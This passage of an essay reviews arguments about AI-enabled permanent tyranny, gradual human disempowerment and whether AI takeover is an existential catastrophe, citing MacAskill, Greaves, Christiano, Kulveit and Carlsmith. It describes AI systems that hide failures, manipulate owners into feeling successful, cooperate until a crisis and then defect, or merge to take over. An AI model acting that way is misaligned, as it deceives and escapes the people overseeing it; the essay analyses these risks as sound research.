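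In a later post on Econlib (2010), Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on a generation of leaders who were not ruthless enough. He thinks Stalin would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. Nobody can test that, but North Korea offers some evidence on the general argument. It has passed power from father to son twice while sharing a border with a much richer and freer country. It managed this partly by keeping its people from seeing how their neighbours live, and it has fallen far behind, as Caplan's argument implies it would. A regime can evidently survive succession, and one with no rivals would not have to isolate its people or fall behind other countries to do so.

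Bostrom similarly argued in 2005 that a bad singleton would face none of the external checks that exist when one state among many is badly run. Other states may overtake or invade that state, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may spread into it, and the example of happier societies may inspire reform. A good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within its borders to guard against its own mistakes.

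### How AI might keep a regime in power

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them for millions of years or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises and extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It could proceed as follows:

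1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It puts the AI in charge of the country, or builds all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the enforcing AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

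MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

A singleton's ruler might never die, and so would not need an heir. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers have wanted to live longer. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state funds on longevity research.

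AI could prevent revolt through surveillance and automated weapons, but Forethought describes a way to make both unnecessary. If most of the beings in a future society are AIs, whoever designs them can choose their preferences, and with enough biological knowledge, parents or governments might do the same for children. The citizens of a dictatorship might then sincerely support it. Adults could also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, and an ambitious party member might do so to prove loyalty. Generations would no longer drift away from their parents' beliefs, and MacAskill thinks this drift may have been an important source of moral progress.

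### Copies and error correction

Storing goals without change for millions of years is easier than it sounds. Suppose the AI is stored as ten trillion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping by accident in any year. In a single copy, about ten million bits would flip every year. But suppose the regime keeps several copies and once a year resets each bit to the value that most copies have. An error then survives only if the same bit has flipped in most of the copies that year. With three copies, about thirty errors would survive each year. With seven copies, about one would survive every three billion years.

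These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A software fault or a saboteur could change the same bits in every copy at once, and the yearly comparison would then preserve the change. More importantly, error correction protects a file but does not ensure that the AI in it will do what its makers intended.

### What could still go wrong

An AI trained to enforce a constitution might have learned a slightly different goal, and the difference might appear only in circumstances that nobody tested. Reloading the original copy of the AI would not reveal the problem, because that copy would have the same fault. After a thousand years, it would also have no information about the disputes it had to settle, and updating it might change its goals.

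Giving someone the authority to repair the AI is dangerous because a faction can seize that authority and rewrite the constitution. But if nobody has it, any fault in the AI remains. Copies of one ruler might also form factions. A thousand copies of Stalin would all want Stalin to rule, but each might want to be the one in charge, and the real Stalin did not trust his colleagues. An impersonal goal, such as enforcing a text, avoids that rivalry, although AIs with different experiences could still interpret the text differently.

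A fault or a coup would not necessarily free the singleton's subjects. It might change the singleton's goal, or the faction it obeys, and leave its control over the world as firm as before.

Unforeseen events are harder to assess. MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been changing constantly so far, but he compares history to a spin of roulette, in which the ball moves unpredictably and then always settles. New inventions have often upset old regimes, but at technological maturity there would be no major ones left to make, and advanced AI could predict and manage most natural disasters. However, a regime would first have to survive the upheavals on the way to maturity, and nobody knows how long they would last. Political surprises could also still happen after maturity.

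In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared present-day society to molten glass that may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes the ideas behind the comparison, including the claim that societies tend to be malleable early and rigid later. The objection is somewhat persuasive, because the historical evidence is mostly of values that became entrenched for a time and then changed. The case for permanent rigidity depends on technologies that do not yet exist. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

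### Distance between the stars

Space settlement would make central control difficult. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light-years away, so a government on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply to any order it sent there. An order would take about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

A singleton could try to send its constitution with the settlers. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to launch small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. Each could carry an AI and the machinery to build an industrial base. But every additional settlement would increase the risk that one breaks away. If a thousand settlements each had a one in a million chance per year of breaking away, one would break away about every thousand years.

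MacAskill thinks it plausible that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, the singleton could not retake a settlement that broke away. Under Bostrom's definition, it might no longer be a singleton, because an independent power would exist within reach. But the inhabitants of the other 999 settlements would be no better off, so a singleton can end while nearly all of the loss it caused continues.

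### How a small yearly risk adds up

Each of these weaknesses might pose very little danger in any one year. But if the chance of collapse is p every year, whatever has happened before, the chance that a regime lasts n years is

(1 − p)^n

A regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 10,000.

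| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | Almost none |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

For a singleton to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of ending would have to be about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has demonstrated anything close to that reliability.

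The figures also help explain a disagreement about how likely permanent tyranny is. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. An early version of the 80,000 Hours profile describes this as a 5 per cent risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism and calls it much too high, because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. A later version puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. If its yearly risk of collapse stays constant, a regime with an even chance of lasting 1,000 years has only about a one in a thousand chance of lasting 10,000. Caplan could therefore be right about a thousand-year regime even if a perpetual one is extremely unlikely.

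### When the risk keeps falling

The formula applies only if the yearly risk is constant, but Forethought argues that a regime could keep reducing it. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If it happened, the point of no return could come long before anyone had the means to rule forever.

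Whether the process works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next twenty and 2.5 per cent in the next forty, with the risk halving each time the period doubles. The regime then has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. If the risk instead stays at 10 per cent in each of these lengthening periods, the regime has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 17 per cent chance of lasting more than a million, but it will eventually fall. A regime has a chance of lasting for ever only if the risks of all its future periods add up to a finite total.

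If a singleton's yearly risk of collapse never falls below some fixed level above zero, it is certain to collapse eventually, unless the universe becomes uninhabitable first. Continually lowering that risk would be hard. Leaders can reduce the dangers they know about, such as rebellion, but an undiscovered fault in the AI might be as dangerous in year 50,000 as in year 50.

People living under the regime could learn very little about whether it is permanent by waiting. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI has made the regime practically unbreakable, and a 90 per cent chance that it faces a 0.1 per cent risk of collapse each year. If it survives for a thousand years, their estimate of the chance that it is unbreakable should rise only to about 23 per cent. After five thousand years, it should be about 94 per cent.

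### Secret lock-in

Greaves describes a case, "Secret lock-in", in which most people cannot tell whether a regime is permanent. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this.

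Now suppose the public finds out. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and the discovery only reveals it. A definition of existential catastrophe that gives this answer is surprisingly hard to find. One simple approach is to track how the expected value of the future changes, given the evidence people have. But in this case expected value collapses when the news comes out, so the news would count as the catastrophe. If the secret never came out, there might be no catastrophe at all by this standard. The approach also fails for human extinction, which leaves nobody to revise their expectations.

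Greaves therefore asks how the expected value would differ if a given event happened, using the evidence available beforehand. There are two ways to work this out. *Conditioning* on an event means asking what one should believe on learning that it has happened. *Imaging* on an event, in the version Greaves uses, means asking what would follow if it did happen, while holding fixed everything it does not cause. A barometer's fall is evidence of a coming storm but does not cause one, so conditioning on the fall makes a storm more probable, whereas imaging on it does not.

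In Secret lock-in, suppose that people give a 20 per cent chance to the regime being permanent, and that the future is worth 2 if the regime is permanent and 100 if it is not and the resistance wins. Before the discovery, the expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.4. If the evidence of permanence is completely reliable, conditioning on the discovery raises the chance of permanence to 100 per cent and lowers the expected value to 2. The discovery has apparently destroyed more than 97 per cent of the future's expected value, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

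Imaging leaves the chance of permanence at 20 per cent, because finding evidence does not make a regime permanent. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the evidence would be convincing but false. The expected value stays at 80.4, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. This would change if false evidence led the resistance to give up. The expected value would then fall, as it should, because the discovery would have cut off victories the resistance would otherwise have won.

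Philosophers disagree about a similar distinction in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. You should therefore take only the closed box if you judge the choices by conditioning, and both boxes if you judge them by imaging.

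Greaves prefers imaging but does not regard the matter as settled. Calling the discovery a catastrophe might do no practical harm, because people probably could not make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. The result of imaging also depends on how the event is described, and the same takeover can be described in different ways. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", and people see only a 20 per cent chance that such a regime would be permanent, the expected loss might be too small to count as a catastrophe. If it is "a dictatorship with unbeatable AI takes over", the loss is nearly total.

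### Objective chances and old catastrophes

Another approach is to use the objective chances and ignore what people know. Once the AI is in place, the chance of escape is close to zero whether or not anyone realises it. On this approach, expected value falls when the AI takes over and does not change when people find out.

It is hard to say what these chances are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always has a probability of 1 given a complete description of every particle, so no event could change the expected value. Greaves therefore suggests using the kind of chances that people use when they describe the world on a larger scale. In this sense, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even if physics already determines how it will fall. John F. Kennedy could likewise have been right when he estimated that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis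 was between one in three and even.

But the chances can depend on how the situation is described. Suppose the dictators' AI contains an undiscovered software fault that will disable it in three hundred years. Under a political scientist's best theory, the regime might have a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, while under a complete description of the code it would have none. Greaves thinks that one level of description may be privileged, or that the term "existential catastrophe" may be relative to a level of description. She leans towards evidence and imaging because they avoid this complication.

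A definition based on objective chances does have an advantage for judging past events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everybody has known it since. By 2023, people's evidence already includes the takeover, so neither conditioning nor imaging on it changes the expected value. This seems to imply that no existential catastrophe took place. Such a definition avoids this result by comparing the chances before the takeover with those after it.

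Greaves replies that a speaker in 2023 can say that the takeover *was* a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened. She compares the difficulty to a well-known puzzle about scientific evidence. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory, although the observation was already certain and so, on a simple account, could not make anything more probable. Greaves thinks this puzzle must have a solution, and that something similar should work for old catastrophes.

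### Must the loss last?

A definition based only on expected value does not require a loss to be permanent. Greaves illustrates this with an admittedly unrealistic case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates more people than are expected to live from 2200 onwards, and their lives are nothing but torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

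Suppose a sadist inflicts suffering worth −95 in a future that would otherwise have been worth 100. This destroys 95 per cent of the future's expected value, about as much as extinction would. Yet people in 2200 can expect the same future as if the suffering had never happened. Adding a permanence condition to the definition of existential catastrophe would exclude this case. Bostrom's definition already contains one, and Ord intends one too.

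The condition needs careful wording, because in one sense every loss is permanent. Nothing that happens after 2200 can undo the torture, so the total value of history from the 2020s onwards will always be lower than it would have been. In a footnote on the case, Greaves suggests evaluating the future from each later date instead. By that measure, the future recovers from the sadist's crime by 2200 but never recovers from extinction.

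The condition narrows the definition to keep attention on the outcomes people worry about, such as extinction and lasting tyranny, which lower the value of the whole future. The drawback is that two events could be equally bad and only one would count as existential.

It also excludes a long tyranny from which humanity fully recovers. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes from *The Precipice*, Ord says a dystopia need not last millions of years to count as existential, but it has to close off almost all of humanity's potential, so that when it ends, extinction or collapse is much more likely than recovery. He calls a dystopia that leaves humanity's chances intact a "dark age".

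### What "permanent" should mean

If "permanent" meant certain to last, hardly any regime would qualify. The dictatorship Greaves describes, with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, would not qualify, nor would any regime that a freak accident might bring down.

Some writers require only a long duration, not permanence. *Here Are The Pathways* uses "lock-in" for a feature of the world that stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer, and its author admits this is a bit vague. That standard is reasonable for people trying to prevent a cruel regime from entrenching itself, since a thousand years of tyranny would be appalling on almost any view, but it is too weak for existential catastrophe. If humanity could otherwise have flourished for a hundred million years, a thousand-year regime followed by full recovery would take up only 0.001 per cent of that time.

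Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by predictability. As Forethought quotes them, a feature is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes have any real probability than before. This covers a society that keeps changing within narrow limits, as well as rulers who could give up power at any time but almost certainly never will. A definition that required escape to be impossible would miss those rulers. MacAskill points out that their definition doesn't sharply separate lock-in from weaker forms of lasting influence.

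"Very probable" is the best of the three readings, provided it means that the loss would very probably last for most of the time humanity could otherwise have had, not that a particular government would very probably survive. Greaves's dictatorship then qualifies. A regime with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of collapse does not qualify if recovery would follow, even though it would have a nine in ten chance of outlasting everyone alive at its founding. It would qualify if its collapse were likely to kill everybody.

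## Can humanity lose control for good without a singleton?

People could lose control of the future for good without any single agent taking it from them. Since 2019, several writers have described how companies and governments might hand over more and more of their work to AI because it is cheaper and better than human labour. These institutions would go on competing much as they do today, and nobody would stage a coup, but eventually no human could direct them.

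### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but more because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn because businesses need their labour.

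From there the argument goes in steps:

1. AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for human labour and judgement in almost every role.
2. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not, so most of them adopt it.
3. As these institutions stop needing people, strikes, votes and spending lose their force, and the institutions drift away from what people want.
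4. The drift spreads, because a company that gains money can use it to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

No AI has to seek power for this to happen. Each one could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose, for example, that the part people control starts at 95 per cent of the economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the part that AI systems direct towards other ends starts at 5 per cent and grows by 30 per cent a year. After twenty years, people have 81 per cent more than they started with, but only about 15 per cent of the total. After thirty years, they have less than 2 per cent of the total. Disempowerment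 becomes absolute if AI-run businesses then outbid people for land, energy and materials.

Rising incomes would therefore be a poor sign that people were keeping control. Rising wages might be a poor sign too, because in a simplified model inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

The arguments about culture and the state have the same form. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited its harm. That limit would not apply to an ideology that AI systems could write, spread and act on. A small early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour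 in another company's model. Governments have always needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxed AI profits and used machines as police would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and paying everybody an income, would only move the problem from the economy to the state. People would come to depend on the government for their income at a time when it no longer needed them.

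They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, with the last survivors most likely dying in the 2040s. This estimate is his personal judgement, and it is far more pessimistic than the argument requires.

### Why people might fail to notice

People with votes and savings would have strong reasons to stop this process early. In his 2019 post *What failure looks like*, Christiano had already suggested why they might not. Trial and error is a powerful way to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, which widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. An AI that a police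 force trains to reduce reported crime may begin by preventing some crime, but may eventually find that discouraging complaints and hiding failures work better.

Investors could have the same problem. They would still own shares in very profitable companies and sometimes try to use the money to change the world, but their AI advisers would have learned to make them *feel* that they had succeeded. For a while, people could spot such failures and choose better measures. As the world grew more complicated, they would have to give that job to AI as well, and judge its work by yet more measures. Christiano doubts that there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

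The second half of the post describes a more violent scenario. Training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them might stop cooperating at about the same time, and military leaders might find that their orders had no effect.

Carl Shulman complained in the comments on Christiano's post that readers had come away thinking it involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that they were an important part of the second half, and thought a robot takeover might follow within about a year of people losing control. He added that the slow phase might be short in calendar time. A gradual loss of control can therefore be the start of an AI takeover rather than an alternative to one.

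### Competition as the cause

Bostrom had worried about competition long before this, although in the context of evolution. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, a paper from about the same time as his note on singletons, he imagines uploads that buy specialised software to do more and more of their thinking. For example, a mind that can rent a better arithmetic module doesn't need its own. If it pays to replace every part of a mind, the economy could keep growing until no one in it is conscious.

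The playful minds of his 2002 paper would disappear for a similar reason. Suppose minds that only work increase their resources by 10 per cent a year, and minds that leave some time for play increase theirs by 9 per cent. The share of resources held by the minds that only work would then rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about a thousand years, without anyone attacking or even disliking the playful minds.

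Bostrom thought that a singleton could prevent this by deliberately changing which traits help a mind to spread. On this view, a singleton might protect humanity from a permanent loss. The remedies for gradual disempowerment raise the same possibility. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and restricting what AI systems may own, but warn that if only some countries did this, people might have the least influence in the most powerful economies. An agreement that could hold every country to such rules indefinitely would come close to being a singleton.

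### Accumulative risk

A gradual loss of control could also end in sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

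Kasirzadeh's main scenario takes place in 2040. Fakes have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would be existential on its own, but each makes the others harder to deal with. She borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how faults spread through connected parts, as when the failure of one power station overloads the next.

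Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a world in which nothing has to break down. The economy may be booming when people lose the last of their influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups both ideas as a process with many agents and no single defining event. In its example, widespread use of AI leads to mass unemployment, which leaves people unable to afford to live. Testing one model before its release would do little to prevent that, so much of the work would have to come later, in managing how society uses AI and meeting people's basic needs.

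The lack of a defining event makes definitions of existential catastrophe awkward to apply. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Greaves's expected-value formula has a similar difficulty. If each of 300 changes removes 1 per cent of the remaining expected value, together they remove 95 per cent, yet no single change comes near her thresholds of 50 or 90 per cent. The loss counts as existential only if the whole process is treated as the event.

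### Could owners and voters keep control?

People would still own the companies and elect the governments, and good AI advice might help them do both better. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents and uses part of this argument to answer the fear that such corporations would speed up human disempowerment. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that they can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs.

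Property does not guarantee influence when the economy is changing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners do not necessarily lose everything, though, and many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations.

The evidence about voters comes mostly from rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that governments living on revenue from AI might become like them. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. The situation of their citizens, who have received subsidies and public-sector jobs but cannot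 vote their rulers out, is closer to relative disempowerment.

Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that a government's dependence on its people may matter more for creating democracy than for preserving it. Norway's history also fits the paper's advice to tax AI early, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. But Norway's government still needed workers, teachers and soldiers after the oil arrived, whereas a fully automated state would not need them.

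In reply to Christiano, Shulman doubted that people could keep partial control of the world for long. He argued that if they have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to align the next systems and undo the manipulation, and that if they have lost the power to do that, they will soon lose almost everything else. Christiano thought the most typical outcome was that people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

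But aligning every AI with its owner would not remove the competition between owners. Fishermen with honest advisers may all know that they are overfishing, yet each still has a reason to keep fishing. They need an agreement to limit their catch. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could help people reach agreements, and their proposed remedies include AI delegates and better tools for collective bargaining. So the objection is a good one if aligned AI arrives in time to help with negotiations, and if enough powerful people still have something to gain from negotiating.

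### Could a slow loss be reversed?

A slow process also gives people time to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts of gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how societies have usually behaved. People respond to what they *think* is happening. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail, for example, can cause it to fail by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise set off political movements and conflicts long before AI could take control. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

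The criticism is partly fair, since neither account models organised resistance in any detail. But Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in as well as mobilisation, and a violent conflict over AI might leave people weaker. His argument makes the future harder to predict, but it does not show that the good outcomes are more likely.

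Resistance in one country might also fail because of competition from others. If a country that restricts AI grows by 3 per cent a year while its neighbours grow by 15 per cent, the size of its economy relative to theirs falls by two-thirds within a decade. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gives other reasons why people could not eventually undo the handover. They would have no alternative to the AI systems, the systems would be strong enough to stop them, and AIs that opposed the change would be doing nearly everything important in the world.

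*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a higher standard of proof than most accounts of gradual loss meet. Delegating decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people who can still take those decisions back. A complete argument has to explain how people would lose their right to make decisions, their alternatives to AI, and the institutions that could revise the arrangement. For now, the case that the first losses would occur is much stronger than the case that nobody could ever reverse them.

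Research on current AI use bears only on the beginning of the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches real conversations with language models for what it calls situational disempowerment, in which a person might come away with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. Following an AI's advice does not count on its own, since the advice may be good. The paper connects this to the larger scenario by suggesting that people will have to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous AI. This kind of evidence can show whether individuals are giving up their judgement, but not whether companies and governments have stopped responding to them.

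The lack of a singleton both helps and hurts the chances of recovery. If ten AI-run states each had an independent 10 per cent chance of collapsing in the next century, the chance that at least one would collapse is 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single world state that is equally fragile. People would therefore have more opportunities to regain power somewhere. But any state they regained would have to survive among AI-run rivals, since the chance that all ten would collapse in the same century is only one in ten billion. It would face the same pressures that drove people out of power the first time. Whether the loss of control is permanent therefore depends less on how long any one regime lasts than on whether a human-run society could compete with the rest.

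### Would many AIs stay many?

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), argues that several AIs with different goals could coexist for a long time with none able to destroy or control the others, because a rival usually needs less strength to resist domination than the leader needs to impose it. Wu also thinks people would be safer among several AIs, since one might protect humanity if it believed its competitors had more to gain from human extinction.

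Competing AIs might nevertheless have good reasons to merge. Wei Dai, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, pointed out that AIs might be able to merge their goals and become copies of each other, avoiding the quarrels and divided loyalties that slow down large human organisations. Some countries might forbid companies' AIs from merging, but those that allowed it would gain an economic advantage. One AI might end up controlling a country's whole economy, and could then become strong enough to take over the world.

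AIs could also merge instead of going to war. If two AIs held 60 and 40 per cent of the world's resources, and fighting would destroy a good part of the total, both could do better by building a joint successor that gives 60 per cent of the weight to the first AI's goal and 40 per cent to the second's. Neither could break the deal after the merger, because they would no longer be separate parties.

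Before merging, however, each AI would have to check that the successor really had the agreed goals, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Developers cannot directly read the goals of today's models. An AI that expected to be much stronger in ten years might also refuse to merge on terms based on its present strength. Wei Dai worried that the advantages of merging would encourage AIs to fix their values early, since AIs with explicit, unchanging goals might find it easier to combine. A merger could then permanently preserve a poor version of human values.

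Shulman described a mixed outcome. AI systems might take over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control, and the three might then coexist. Such a world would have no singleton, and humanity would have lost most of its influence.

### Is the idea of a singleton too broad?

Some of these outcomes would count as singletons even without any conquest. If all advanced AIs converged on the same values, that would also count as a singleton, since Bostrom considers shared values a route to one.

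| Outcome | Singleton? | Do people have control? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI dominates the rest | Yes | No |
| AI-run states and companies keep competing | No | No |
| Competing AIs merge | Yes, if no outside rival remains | No |
| AIs make a treaty and can stop anyone from breaking it | Yes | No |
| All advanced AIs converge on the same values | Yes, on Bostrom's account | Only if those values require it |
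| AI takes over some states but not others | No | In some places |

The case of shared values is hard to reconcile with the rest of his definition, which requires the power to prevent any threat to the singleton's supremacy. A world of AIs with the same values might be unable to stop the first one whose values changed.

Bostrom defined "singleton" broadly because he wanted one name for every world order that can solve global coordination problems. This makes the category useful but weakens the singleton hypothesis as a prediction. The hypothesis sets no deadline, so a thousand years of rivalry would not refute it. It would be false if life from Earth died out while still divided, but no one would survive to observe that.

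The hypothesis's breadth also affects how to read Bostrom's view that it is more likely true than not. A forecaster might give a 15 per cent chance to conquest, 15 per cent to a treaty, 10 per cent to a merger and 15 per cent to shared values. If these are mutually exclusive, the total is 55 per cent, although each is unlikely. Someone who quoted that total as the chance of an AI conquest would overstate it by a factor of almost four.

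A testable prediction that a singleton will form would need a date, a place and a power that observers could check. One example is that within thirty years of AI becoming able to do nearly all human work, one government, organisation, AI system or treaty body will be able to stop anyone on Earth from building a rival AI or army, and will keep this ability for at least fifty years. The prediction would fail if two or more powers could still defy each other at the end of the thirty years. Observers could check whether any country had ignored an order without consequences, and who controlled the most advanced chip factories and the weapons able to survive a first strike. Shared values would count only if someone could enforce them. Separate predictions for conquest, treaty and merger would be better still, because the evidence for each is different.

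People could lose control with or without a singleton, so none of these predictions would settle whether they had kept it. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measurements for that, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

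## Would an AI takeover or a singleton be an existential catastrophe?

Writers on AI risk often merge three questions about an AI takeover: whether humanity loses control of its future, whether it dies out, and whether the future loses most of its value. The answers can differ. Under a benevolent AI singleton, people might lose control but live well for millions of years. People might also keep control but die out because they all chose not to have children, or survive and stay in control but waste nearly all of the future's potential value.

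### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first published in 2021, treats the loss of control and the loss of value as separate premises. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help those plans succeed. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

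Each premise is a claim about what will be true by 2070. The table gives Carlsmith's credence (his degree of confidence) in each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Credence | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
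| Some seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He asks readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

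Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can understate the risk. Someone who is reluctant to call anything nearly certain will get a lower result by splitting the argument into more steps. A catastrophe could also happen even if a premise were false, for instance if AI systems that lacked one of the three properties sought power anyway. The first two premises also seem much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. AI systems already outdo the best humans at some kinds of research, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and act. With both premises at 100 per cent and the others unchanged, the overall probability is about 10 per cent.

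AIs could disempower humanity without forming a singleton. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no power over what humans do to them, even though no single person or institution rules the world.

The sixth premise of Carlsmith's argument links loss of control to loss of value. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes the premise as the claim that disempowerment would drastically reduce the future's expected value. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also lists permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

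Carlsmith gave the sixth premise 95 per cent but admitted he had not thought about it very much. A reader who accepted the 5.4 per cent chance that people permanently lose control, but gave the sixth premise 50 per cent, would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 2.7 per cent. A reader who gave the premise 20 per cent would put it at 1.1 per cent.

### Could an AI civilisation be valuable?

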